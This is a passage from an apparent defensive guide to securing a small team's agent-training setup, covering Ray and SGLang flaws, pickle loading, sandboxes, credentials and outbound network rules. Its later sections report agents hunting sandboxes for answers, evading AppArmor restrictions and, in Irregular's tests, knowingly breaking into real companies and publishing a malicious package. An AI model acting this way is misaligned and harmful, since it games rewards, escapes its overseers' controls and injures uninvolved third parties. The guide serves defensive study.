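A small team could easily mistake such an attack for misbehaviour by its agent, or the reverse. The ROME incident also involved mining and outgoing remote connections, and the engineers at first suspected an intruder. Ray's list of past jobs is a good first place to check. A job that nobody on the team submitted suggests that an intruder used the job interface, although the agent's code could also have submitted it if the sandbox can reach Ray.

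Ray's dashboard can miss stolen GPU time. On one cluster it reported no GPU use while programs occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory, so the team should also check the figures from the GPU driver. If the team finds an intruder, it should rebuild the machine and replace every key that was on it. Deleting the cryptocurrency miner is not enough, because these attackers added their own SSH keys and scheduled their software to download again every 15 minutes.

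### An attack through the developer's browser

A firewall around the cluster does not protect the laptop on which a team member tests the training script. Ray on a laptop normally accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, but those programs include the web browser, which runs code from every site its user visits.

Ray's developers tried to block attacks from web pages by making Ray refuse any request that identified itself as coming from a browser. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-62593, reports that a script on a web page could get past this check in Firefox and Safari, but not in Chrome, by changing how its requests identified themselves. Browsers also stop a page from communicating freely with other addresses, but an attacker can get around this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the local machine as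 the same place. An attacker could therefore run commands on the laptop of a developer who was running Ray and, in either browser, opened a malicious page or was shown a malicious advertisement.

A malicious page can also use the browser to reach Ray servers elsewhere on a private network. In the example team of three, an attacker could attack the training node through a colleague's laptop if the laptop and node share a network. Ray's login blocks this route because the malicious page doesn't have the secret.

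The advisory scores the flaw 9.4 out of 10, which is critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one level lower because the attack needs both a visit to a malicious page and successful DNS rebinding. The lower rating is reasonable for a single laptop, but a developer's machine often holds credentials for the rest of the team's systems.

Godinho, in *RondoDox Botnet*, describes a network of hijacked devices whose operators tried to exploit the flaw on decoy servers on 24 November 2025, two days before its official publication. The attempt could not have worked because their requests were still labelled as coming from a browser.

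On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to update. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA publishes no details of the attacks, so it is unclear whether they hit laptops or servers. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, accepts the listing on Anyscale's behalf and says that version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, fixes the flaw. He advises users to look for old copies of Ray in stored machine images and long-lived notebooks, which people forget to update.

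### How many Ray servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but this figure is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article they write "over 200,000" and explain that they could confirm only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Some of the rest are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A chart in the article describes a tenfold increase, but the text gives the earlier number as a few thousand, and ten times that is far below 230,000. The Next Web later reported that 230,000 servers were "scanned", which is different from saying they were exposed.

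Other counts are much lower. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (Censys, 2024) reports 315 exposed Ray dashboards in March 2024, though Censys could not determine which versions they ran. In October 2025, Censys counted 183,000 addresses for 43 AI tools. A month later, Oligo reported 230,000 for Ray alone. If Ray is one of the 43 tools, the two companies cannot be counting the same thing.

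Oligo's count of 230,000 Ray servers looks most doubtful when compared with Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198* (2025), which gives about 2,100 instances vulnerable to CVE-2025-62593. Every Ray version before 2.52.0 has that flaw, so every Ray server on the internet had it when Oligo published its count in mid-November 2025. If the 230,000 servers were real, more than 99 per cent would have had to update or disappear by March 2026, when Positive Technologies last revised its entry. It is hard to believe that so many owners who had left their servers open would have updated them or taken them down by then.

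Part of the gap probably comes from the method. Shadowserver, an organization that tracks exposed systems, distinguishes in its *Dashboard overview* between counting systems that respond to internet scans and assessing whether they are vulnerable. The 230,000 figure appears to count every system that responded, including decoys. Positive Technologies does not explain its figure either, and internet scans cannot detect laptops that are open only to the browser attack. A few thousand exposed Ray servers is therefore a more defensible estimate than a few hundred thousand. The difference matters little to a team with one open dashboard, because attackers search automatically and would find it in either case.

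### Inference servers that accept new weights

The example team's inference server has to load new weights about 400 times during its run, whereas a chatbot's server loads the model once, when it starts. Restarting the server each time would waste GPU time, so inference servers offer a control interface that the trainer can use to load weights from a file or transfer them directly from other GPUs. Anyone else who reaches that interface may be able to replace or copy the model.

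SGLang, one of the two common inference servers, had serious problems of this kind in 2026. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published two notices about them in July. The earlier notice, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), concerns an optional backup system for very large models. When a team turns this system on, it opens a network port that requires no login, and a stranger can run programs on the server through it.

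Two weeks later CERT/CC described six more flaws:

| Flaw | Part of SGLang | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15978 | Sending weights between GPUs, when no API key is set | Copy all the model's weights |
| CVE-2026-15976 | Loading new weights from disk | Run code hidden in a model file |
| CVE-2026-15969 | Loading an adapter, a small set of additional weights | Run code sent in the request |
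| CVE-2026-15977 | Reporting the server's settings, when only the administrator's key is set | Read the other keys |
| CVE-2026-15974 | Fetching images named in a request | Read local files and reach internal services |
| CVE-2026-15971 | An optional "dumper" system | Run code on the server |

The first three flaws involve functions that change or move weights. A company that only serves a chatbot can switch these functions off, but a training team needs some of them. Because of the fourth flaw, a team that protects only the administrator's functions with a key exposes its other secrets by doing so.

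On 30 July these six flaws had no patches, and CERT/CC had failed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers. The earlier flaw had no patch either. Neither notice lists a fixed version, so a team that uses SGLang has to look up all seven flaws in the project's own advisories and assume any without a listed fix is still open. In the meantime, CERT/CC recommends keeping the server off untrusted networks, turning off unused functions and setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false.

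### How unsafe pickle loading spread

That setting concerns pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows when it loads the file. Pickle is convenient for passing data between trusted programs, but the instructions can include any command, so loading a pickle file is dangerous if a stranger could have sent it.

Oligo Security traced one such mistake through several inference servers and named it ShadowMQ. In 2024 its researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and loaded them with pickle without checking who had sent them. The researchers then found nearly the same code elsewhere. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both.

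| Software | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: kept the channel but added a check on the sender |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
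| SGLang | No separate CVE at first | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connection points open to the internet. ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, and Oligo says only that some of them clearly belonged to inference servers. The history of the code is better evidence, because it shows that developers copied a fast component from a respected project along with its flaw, and that a fix in the original did not reach the copies. The SGLang flaw of 16 July 2026 repeats the pattern in another part of the program, more than a year after vLLM's fix.

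Training frameworks have the same weakness in components that inference servers lack. verl includes a script that merges the pieces of a checkpoint into one model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50461* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the script loaded these pieces with pickle's protections turned off. An attacker would have to persuade someone to download a prepared file and put it in the right folder, which explains the medium severity score of 6.5. This is plausible among researchers who often exchange checkpoints. The entry names version 3.0.0 of verl, but the framework's releases have numbers such as 0.6.0 and 0.9.1, so a tool that compares version numbers may miss the flaw. Checking the script itself for `weights_only=False` is safer.

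The reward server in OmniGen2-RL, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's reinforcement learning code for an image generator, accepted pickle data in web requests without requiring a login, so attackers could run their own code on it. GCVE's *OmniGen2-RL Reward Server Unsafe Deserialization RCE* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 and 9.8 on two versions of the standard severity scale and links to a patch. It put the chance of exploitation at about 0.1 per cent in May 2026, probably because few people run this software.

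The design matters more than the particular program, since many agent-training teams also put their verifier behind a small web server. Someone who takes over that server can decide what the model learns. If the sandbox can reach the server, the agent's own code could do the same.

### Checkpoints, packages and shared environments

A team that closes its network still brings in software from outside every day. Checkpoints are the easiest to make safe, because weights are only numbers and the safetensors format stores nothing else. Files in older formats, often with names ending in `.bin` or `.pt`, can contain commands that run when the file is loaded with Python's pickle module. A team can load one unintentionally, because SGLang falls back to pickle when given a `.bin` file (CVE-2026-15976).

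Packages have no such safe form, because a package is a program. The malicious telnyx release was on PyPI for less than four hours, but a training node that automatically installed the newest version during that time would have run it. The malware could then have reached the node's copies of the weights, the experiment log's key and any cloud credentials. Malicious software can also come from familiar websites. In ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers distributed mining software through GitHub, some of it from an account that contained only downloadable programs and no source code.

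A shared environment contains executable code in several places, although people tend to think of it as data. The code that sets up the tasks and scores the answers is usually a Python package that the trainer imports, so it runs outside the sandbox with the trainer's permissions. The container image includes a whole file system of other people's software. The tests run each time the verifier scores a rollout, which is 204,800 times for the example team.

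An environment can also do damage without any hidden program. An outsider could alter the verifier so that it rewards the wrong behaviour, and text in the task files could give the agent a reason to misbehave, as Zhang and colleagues showed with planted files. A virus scanner would detect neither, so the team has to read the scoring code, which is usually short, and a sample of the tasks in any environment it adopts.

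### A procedure for the example team

The example team has to protect its rented node and three laptops. The steps below start with those that stop the most attacks for the least work.

1. Put the node on a private network. The rental provider's firewall should accept only SSH connections, and only from the team's own addresses or through a virtual private network (VPN). Ray, the inference server, the reward server and the experiment log should listen on the machine's internal address, 127.0.0.1, and never on 0.0.0.0, which opens them to every network the machine is connected to. Team members can view the dashboard through an SSH tunnel. This step comes first because it also works against flaws that nobody has discovered or fixed. A team that later moves to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines, can use the network rules and certificates that Chen, Jiang and colleagues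 describe in recent versions of KubeRay. Google Cloud also advises giving Ray's accounts there no permissions until they need some.

2. Require a login everywhere, including the laptops. For Ray, the team generates a token, copies it to each machine that needs it and sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Newer versions turn the login on by default in more cases, but setting it explicitly avoids having to know which. Ray's instructions mention some limits. The token never expires, Ray stores it as readable text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the team uses a tunnel or something similar. It belongs in a file that only its owner can read, outside any folder that the sandboxes can see. On SGLang the team should set the ordinary API key as well as the administrator's. Each person needs a separate SSH key, so that the team can remove one without locking out the others. Cloud and database passwords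 that the run doesn't need should not be on the node at all.

3. Install security updates, beginning with Ray 2.52.0 or later on the node and all three laptops. Updating comes after the first two steps because it is often too late or impossible. GreyNoise cites a finding by the company VulnCheck that attackers exploited 28.96 per cent of the flaws in its 2025 list on or before the day of publication. For SGLang there was nothing to install in July 2026. Since a new version in the middle of a run can change the results, the team can do routine updates between runs. It should interrupt a run when CISA lists a flaw in software that the team uses and that others can reach.

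4. Load only safe file formats. The team should choose checkpoints in safetensors format, keep `weights_only=True` when loading files with PyTorch, and turn off SGLang's pickle setting. If a model exists only in an older format, someone can convert it in a sandbox without keys or a network connection. Pickle will not disappear entirely, because Ray uses a variant of it for its own messages, so this step cannot replace the first two.

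5. Pin packages and environments. A lock file records the exact version and a digital fingerprint of every package, and the installer then refuses anything else. Environments need the same treatment, with a fixed version of the code and of the container image. Waiting a week before adopting a new release would have avoided the telnyx attack. Security updates are the exception, and the team should install those promptly after checking that the announcement comes from the project itself.

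6. Scan the node from outside. A firewall rule with a typing error looks much like a correct one, and the only way to be sure is to try. From a connection that is not on the VPN, such as a mobile phone, a port scanner should get no answer from the node at all, because the firewall doesn't know the phone's address. Anyscale offers a free tool that checks for open Ray ports. The team should then submit a job through the SSH tunnel without a token. As Ray's documentation shows, the correct result is an error with the code 401, "Unauthorized". Both tests take a few minutes, and the team should repeat them whenever it rents a new node, since the old firewall rules may not apply there.

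## Choosing a sandbox for the agent's code

A firewall and logins keep strangers off the example team's node, but the agent's commands start inside it. How the team runs those commands determines what they can reach. The six common options differ mainly in how well they separate the agent's code from the host's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and devices.

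### Six ways to run the code

The weakest choice is to run the model's code inside the training process, as a Python verifier can. The code then has all the trainer's permissions, and a crash ends the run. This takes no set-up, so it turns up in quick experiments, but no team should use it for commands that a model wrote.

If the agent's code runs in a separate process, the operating system can cap its memory and processor time, and a crash usually leaves the trainer running. walkinglabs' *B.2 Agentic RL Infrastructure*, an online course, shows how to do this in a few lines of Python and recommends it for prototypes. The process in its example still runs as the same user, so it can read that user's files and environment variables and use the network. This access is acceptable for testing the training loop with code the team wrote itself. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a stricter version that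 uses Linux's built-in restrictions and needs no administrator rights, but the code still makes system calls to the host's kernel.

A container gives the code its own file system, process list and network settings. Docker is the usual tool, and most task collections come as Docker images. The weakness of a container is that it shares the host's kernel. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017 and let an ordinary user take over the machine. UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* warns that code in a compromised container could use it to reach the host. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) told administrators to update container hosts as soon as possible, and a day later Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reported that a working exploit was circulating.

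Default container settings are also looser than they need to be. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a tighter set, in which the agent runs as an ordinary user with read-only system files, no special privileges and at most 200 processes. A team can apply these settings with a few command-line options. The paper still describes this container as a weaker boundary than a virtual machine.

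gVisor adds a second kernel, which is an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's requests to the operating system, so the code rarely touches the real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. Compatibility is the larger cost, because some programs need Linux features that gVisor lacks or handles differently.

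A microVM has its own kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that the agent's code would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services, is the best-known of these monitors. It needs either a physical machine or a cloud machine that allows virtual machines inside it, and many rented nodes are neither. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews of recent incidents show determined agents can escape virtual machines as well as containers.

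With a hosted service, the provider runs the sandboxes on its own machines. E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker microVMs, but other hosted services may not, so a team has to ask the provider what kind of isolation it uses.

The start-up times in the table are walkinglabs' rough figures, except for gVisor and hosted services.

| Option | What it stops | What it does not stop | Start-up | Cost | Skill needed |
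|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Nothing | Reading keys and weights, crashing the trainer | None | None | None |
| Separate process | Runaway memory and processor use | Reading the user's files, using the network | 10 ms | None | Low |
| Container | Access to host files that the team did not mount | Kernel flaws and kernel crashes | 100 ms | Very little | Moderate |
| Container with gVisor | Most attacks on the host's kernel | Flaws in gVisor itself | Close to a container's | Some speed, some failed tasks | Moderate |
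| MicroVM | Kernel attacks and crashes spreading to the host | Flaws in the virtual machine monitor | 125 ms | More memory, suitable hardware | High |
| Hosted service | Direct access to the training node | Flaws in the provider's isolation | Often under a second | Usage fees | Low |

None of the six options stops the agent from using a key that the team put in the sandbox or a network connection that the rules allow.

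Faster start-up is a poor reason to prefer containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, somewhat longer than the figure walkinglabs gives. An extra 200 milliseconds on each of the example team's 204,800 rollouts would add only about 11 hours in total, or about five minutes if 128 sandboxes run at once. Loading the task's image takes much longer. In Amazon's records, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

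*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares single containers, containers managed by Kubernetes, a hosted service and full cloud virtual machines. The hosted service started fastest, and the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start. On a realistic repair task, the gap between the hosted service and the virtual machine shrank to a factor of 1.9. A rollout of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 seconds on the slowest, not counting the model's own time. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so the ranking deserves some caution. For a small team, the ranking is less useful than the finding that the differences shrink as tasks become more realistic.

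### What went wrong at DeepSeek, Amazon and Reflection

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of what agents do to their sandboxes. It describes the platform DeepSeek has used to train its models since V3.2. One unit of about 160 machines creates some three million sandboxes a day. The platform runs short programs in reusable containers, most software tasks in dedicated containers, security tasks in Firecracker microVMs, and tasks that need a complete system, such as Android, in full virtual machines.

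Some agents searched the sandbox for answers instead of solving the task. They looked through the platform's files and logs for anything left behind, and tried to forge requests on the internal channels that carry commands into the sandbox. Some tried to replace a system program the platform relied on. After DeepSeek restricted access to these files and channels, one agent tried to get around the restriction with an obscure file-system function. The attempt corrupted the file system, which then shut down.

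Other agents caused damage by accident. One searched every file on the system, including special files that the kernel provides, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In a security exercise, an agent ran attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine, which also crashed the kernel. Another started a command that prints text forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output.

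DeepSeek responded with network rules for each sandbox and with AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files and internal channels a program may use, even when it runs as the administrator. Huang and colleagues say that these controls solve only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive acts such as triggering kernel bugs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a newer model, supports this view, reporting that in some attempts agents exploited recently disclosed flaws, including one in AppArmor.

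Neither report gives counts, so the rate of misbehaviour cannot be estimated from them. DeepSeek's models are also far larger than the example team's eight-billion-parameter model, which may be less inventive in looking for answers. However, the accidents do not require inventiveness, because any agent with a command line can search the whole file system or print endlessly.

Amazon runs its sandboxes as ordinary containers, in which the agent has administrator rights. Yan and colleagues explain that Amazon uses containers because microVMs would need different machines and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that enforces the company's network rules. They don't claim that their sandboxes could withstand a malicious program from another team on the same machine.

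Most of the reported failures came from the service around the containers. When a training job cancelled a request, the sandbox sometimes started anyway, with nobody responsible for it, and 5,904 sandboxes were still waiting for removal at the end of one stress test. Commands that timed out left other processes behind, which blocked the sandbox. In one check, six sandboxes were labelled as having no internet access, but all six could reach the internet. The label was separate from the block, which only a modified version of the software installed. The service now applies the label only if it also installs the blocking rules.

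Reflection, which trained its Beam model on more than 100 million rollouts, started with gVisor alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that this stopped working well as tasks became more complex, particularly those that use several containers. A growing number of tasks ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs, so the company moved them to Kata Containers, which puts each sandbox in a microVM. The report does not give security as the reason for the move, but a subtle sandbox bug is still a training problem because it can make a correct solution fail and teach the model to avoid it.

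### A choice for the example team

The most useful step for the example team is to move the agent's code off the GPU node. Code that escapes from a sandbox on a separate machine can reach only other sandboxes, and a kernel crash there interrupts some rollouts but leaves the trainer running. DeepSeek separates its GPU servers from its sandboxes this way, with a single permitted path between them. It also runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so that a crash or memory shortage in one does not spread to the whole physical machine. A small team can get much the same arrangement by renting a cloud server.

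If an average rollout lasts six minutes, the team will have about 120 in progress at any time during its week of training. Yan and colleagues list a server with 96 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory at $4.75 an hour, or about $800 for the week. That is a modest price for keeping the agent away from the weights, although it equals a fifth of the team's GPU bill. Amazon's share is only 1.7 to 4.0 per cent, mainly because its newer GPUs cost about $20 an hour each and the team's cost $3.

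A hosted service based on microVMs suits this team best, since none of its three members has run virtual machines at scale. Before committing, the team should check that the service accepts custom images, allows at least 128 sandboxes at once and can block outbound traffic. The team should also decide whether its tasks may leave its own machines.

If a hosted service is too expensive or the tasks are confidential, the team can rent the separate server and run gVisor on it. The team should first run every task's reference solution there. It can run tasks that fail only under gVisor in containers with the tighter settings described above, or leave them out. Any security exercises should run in a microVM.

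### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An agent can use any credentials in its sandbox without having to escape. They usually get there because someone took a shortcut, such as passing all the trainer's settings to the sandbox when only one was needed, or mounting a home directory to avoid copying a data file.

| What the agent can read | How it gets into the sandbox | How to keep it out |
|---|---|---|
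| Environment variables, such as `HF_TOKEN` or `WANDB_API_KEY` | The launch script copies the trainer's variables | Start with an empty list and add only what the task needs |
| SSH keys, cloud keys and saved logins | The team mounts a home directory | Mount only a fresh copy of the task folder |
| The Docker socket | The team lets the agent start containers | Never mount it; run Docker inside a microVM instead |
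| A model hub token | The sandbox downloads its own models or data | Download them outside and mount them read-only |
| An experiment log key | The sandbox reports its own results | Let the trainer do the logging |
| The server's cloud identity | The cloud provider's metadata service issues keys on request | Block that address and give the server no permissions |

The Docker socket is the most dangerous entry because people often don't think of it as a credential. Programs control Docker through this socket, and a program that can use it can normally start a new container with access to the host's entire file system, which removes the sandbox's isolation. For tasks that needed several containers, Reflection supplied the images from the host as read-only storage, so the sandbox didn't need registry credentials or a network connection to fetch them.

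Teams can easily overlook the metadata service because they don't set it up themselves. Amazon's sandboxes could reach it in two of the four sets of training runs that Yan and colleagues studied. The later runs blocked it along with other outbound traffic. Kubernetes also gives each sandbox a credential, the service-account token, unless the team turns this off, as Amazon has.

Container images can also contain secrets. If someone copies a key into an image and deletes it in a later step, the key remains in an earlier layer. DeepSeek builds its environments under separate accounts and removes leftover data before saving them, mainly to keep answers from leaking to the agent, but the same precaution works for keys.

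Most training tasks need no credential. In Amazon's design, the program that runs the agent stays outside the sandbox and sends in only the commands, so the sandbox never contacts the model. DeepSeek now runs the whole agent program inside the sandbox, so the sandbox has to reach the model. A team that does this can issue a token that works for one rollout and can only request text from the model. If a task depends on a paid outside service, a small program on the host can add the real key to approved requests as they leave. *Tracekit Box* uses this approach, which lets the agent use the key without being able to read or copy it.

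### Resource limits and the reward

Limits protect the server from accidents like those at DeepSeek. They also affect training, because a rollout that hits a limit usually fails its tests. The values below are starting points for the example team's separate server with 128 sandboxes.

| Resource | Starting limit | What it prevents | How it can distort the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 2 virtual processors | One rollout slowing the others | Slow but correct solutions time out |
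| Memory | 1 GiB reserved, 8 GiB at most | The server running out of memory | A brief peak ends a correct rollout |
| Disk | 10 GB of new files | Full storage | Solutions that need large packages fail |
| Processes | 200 | Endless creation of processes | Tests that run in parallel fail |
| Output | 10 MB saved per command | Enormous logs | The agent or verifier misses an important line |
| Rollout length | 50 turns and 30 minutes, plus 30 minutes for the tests | Stuck rollouts | Quick fixes beat careful ones |

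The limits on processor use, memory and time for running tests follow Amazon's practice, and the 50 turns match Cao and colleagues' coding agent. The limits on disk space, output and rollout time are guesses that the team should adjust after a trial.

The two figures for memory reflect advice in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The company ran the same model on the same command-line tasks with different amounts of memory and processor time. When the guaranteed amount was also the maximum, 5.8 per cent of attempts failed because of the infrastructure. With a maximum of three times the recommended amount, the failure rate fell to 2.1 per cent and the scores hardly changed. With no maximum, it fell to 0.5 per cent, but the model also scored six percentage points higher than under the first setting.

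Reserving the full 8 GiB for each sandbox, as Amazon does, would leave room for only 21 on the team's server. Reserving 1 GiB each makes room for all 128, but assumes that few of them will reach the 8 GiB limit at the same time. Amazon's low average memory use makes that likely, but if the server runs short of memory, the team should reduce the number of simultaneous rollouts.

The effect on training can be out of proportion to the error rate. Suppose all eight rollouts of a task are correct, but the server stops one during a short memory peak and the trainer gives it a score of 0. Under the GRPO formula, the stopped rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38 each. The wrongly scored rollout produces the strongest signal in the group and pushes the model away from a correct solution. If such errors were independent and hit 5.8 per cent of rollouts, 38 per cent of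 groups would contain at least one. Anthropic found that most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, so the real damage is smaller.

A memory limit can also change what the model learns during training. In one of Anthropic's tasks, which requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works when memory is plentiful, but under a tight limit the sandbox stops before the agent has written any code. A model that does the mathematics with Python's standard library succeeds in both cases. Training under the tight limit would therefore favour the leaner method, whether or not the team wants that.

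At Amazon, an output limit caused an early editing tool to delete parts of files. The tool read at most the first 2,000 lines of a file and then saved those lines as the complete file. In a test that reproduced the fault, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines. An agent that used this tool on a long file would break the program and lose the reward because of the tool's fault. The tool now reads the whole file and checks it before saving, even if the model sees only part of it. Similarly, Amazon continues to read runaway output but keeps only a limited amount.

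The team also has to decide how to score a rollout that ends early. DeepSeek counts a crash that the agent caused as a failure and reports it to the training system as a "repercussion". Amazon repeats a rollout when it recognizes a fault in its own infrastructure. Both rules make sense if the log records why the sandbox stopped. A rollout in which the agent filled the disk should score 0, because if the team discarded every crash, training would not discourage the model from causing them. If an image failed to load or the server restarted, the team should discard the attempt and run it again.

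The team can find limits that are too tight by running each task's reference solution under them. When Yan and colleagues did this for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 11 solutions passed or failed depending on network access, and four depending on processor settings. In another collection, 22 tasks ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the maintainers instead ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the results.

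### Testing the isolation before a run

Reading the configuration is not enough, as Amazon's mislabelled sandboxes show. The team should also write a short test program and start it exactly as it starts a rollout, with the same image, user account and settings.

1. **Look for keys.** Put a fake key in the trainer's environment, in a home directory and in the project folder, then search for it from inside the sandbox. The program should also confirm that it can't find the Docker socket or get an answer from the metadata service.

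2. **Try to reach other files.** The program should fail to read a checkpoint, change a system file or write outside the task folder. It should then leave a file behind, and the next sandbox should not contain it.

3. **Try the network.** Connections to the trainer, Ray, the inference server, the reward server and a public website should all fail, except those the team has deliberately allowed.

4. **Exceed each limit in turn.** Use too much memory, fill the disk, start too many processes, print without stopping and run past the time limit. A normal rollout in a neighbouring sandbox should finish as usual, and the log should name the limit that the program hit.

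5. **Cancel work halfway.** Start 20 rollouts, cancel them at different moments and check a few minutes later that no sandboxes or processes remain.

6. **Check the tasks.** Each reference solution should pass under the final limits, and an empty solution should fail. Amazon's version of this check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, so 1,000 tasks would take about an hour with 128 sandboxes.

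The first three tests take seconds, so they can run automatically at the start of every training run, and the trainer should stop if one fails. The others are worth repeating when the team changes the server, the images or the sandbox software. The team should also break one setting on purpose to see whether the tests detect it. Amazon did this with 240 sandboxes by declaring a wrong time limit and a wrong random seed, and its check rejected every one.

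## Restricting what the agent can reach over the network

Outbound firewall rules limit what an agent can do more than inbound rules do. The example team's firewall screens incoming connections, which hardly affects an agent that is already inside the network. To download a file, send data out or attack another machine, the agent's code has to open an outgoing connection, and the replies return through that same connection. Most cloud firewalls allow all outgoing connections by default.

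### What an agent can reach from inside

On a university network, a sandbox with ordinary network access can usually contact other computers in the department. It may also reach shared storage that accepts connections from any local address without a password. On a rented cloud server, it can contact the team's other servers on the same private network, including any the team left without a login because it assumed the network was safe.

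The agent can also contact the cloud provider's metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the server itself. If the team has given the server an identity, such as one with permission to read a storage bucket, the service provides temporary credentials for that identity to any program on the server that requests them, including the agent's. An agent could use these credentials to copy checkpoints from cloud storage without accessing the training node. A rule that blocks internet access may not block this address, because the traffic never reaches the internet. On Amazon's cloud, for example, a server's standard firewall rules do not filter it.

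ROME's tunnel and mining traffic went beyond these to the public internet, where an agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with the project.

### The misconfigured test environment at Irregular

The best-documented cases of agents using an internet connection that nobody meant to give them come from 2026 tests of large companies' models. Some of these tests were capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular, which builds test environments for AI developers. In these tasks, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

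Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, belonging to three organizations.

- **A shared name.** Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognized that the system was real, and it carried on.
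- **A published package.** Claude Mythos 5 found fictional setup instructions that named a Python package nobody had published. It uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used.
- **A wide search.** A research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

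The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a batch of transcripts that its first scan had missed. The complete search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models also exploited a real website after the same kind of name clash in an Irregular test. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The total number of incidents is unknown. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different scenarios for its first three incidents.

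Irregular says it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but this check missed a little-known domain. It now plans to repeat the check before each run because people register new domains all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that repeated checks help only if the domain appeared after Irregular had designed the test, and Irregular does not say whether it did. Names ending in `.example` or `.test` are safer because nobody can register them. Blocking outbound traffic would have prevented all the break-ins, whatever the target's name.

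The prompt probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If the network block fails, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement that there is no access becomes false and can mislead the model. Shen's experiment with written limits showed that an instruction is no substitute for a block.

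These models had orders to attack something and are far more capable than an eight-billion-parameter model that repairs bugs, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often the example team's agent would attack a stranger. They are better evidence of how easily spot checks can miss such attacks. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Testing the network before the first run would have taken minutes. Anthropic lists such a test, along with live monitoring, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

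### How Arctic-SWE blocks outbound traffic

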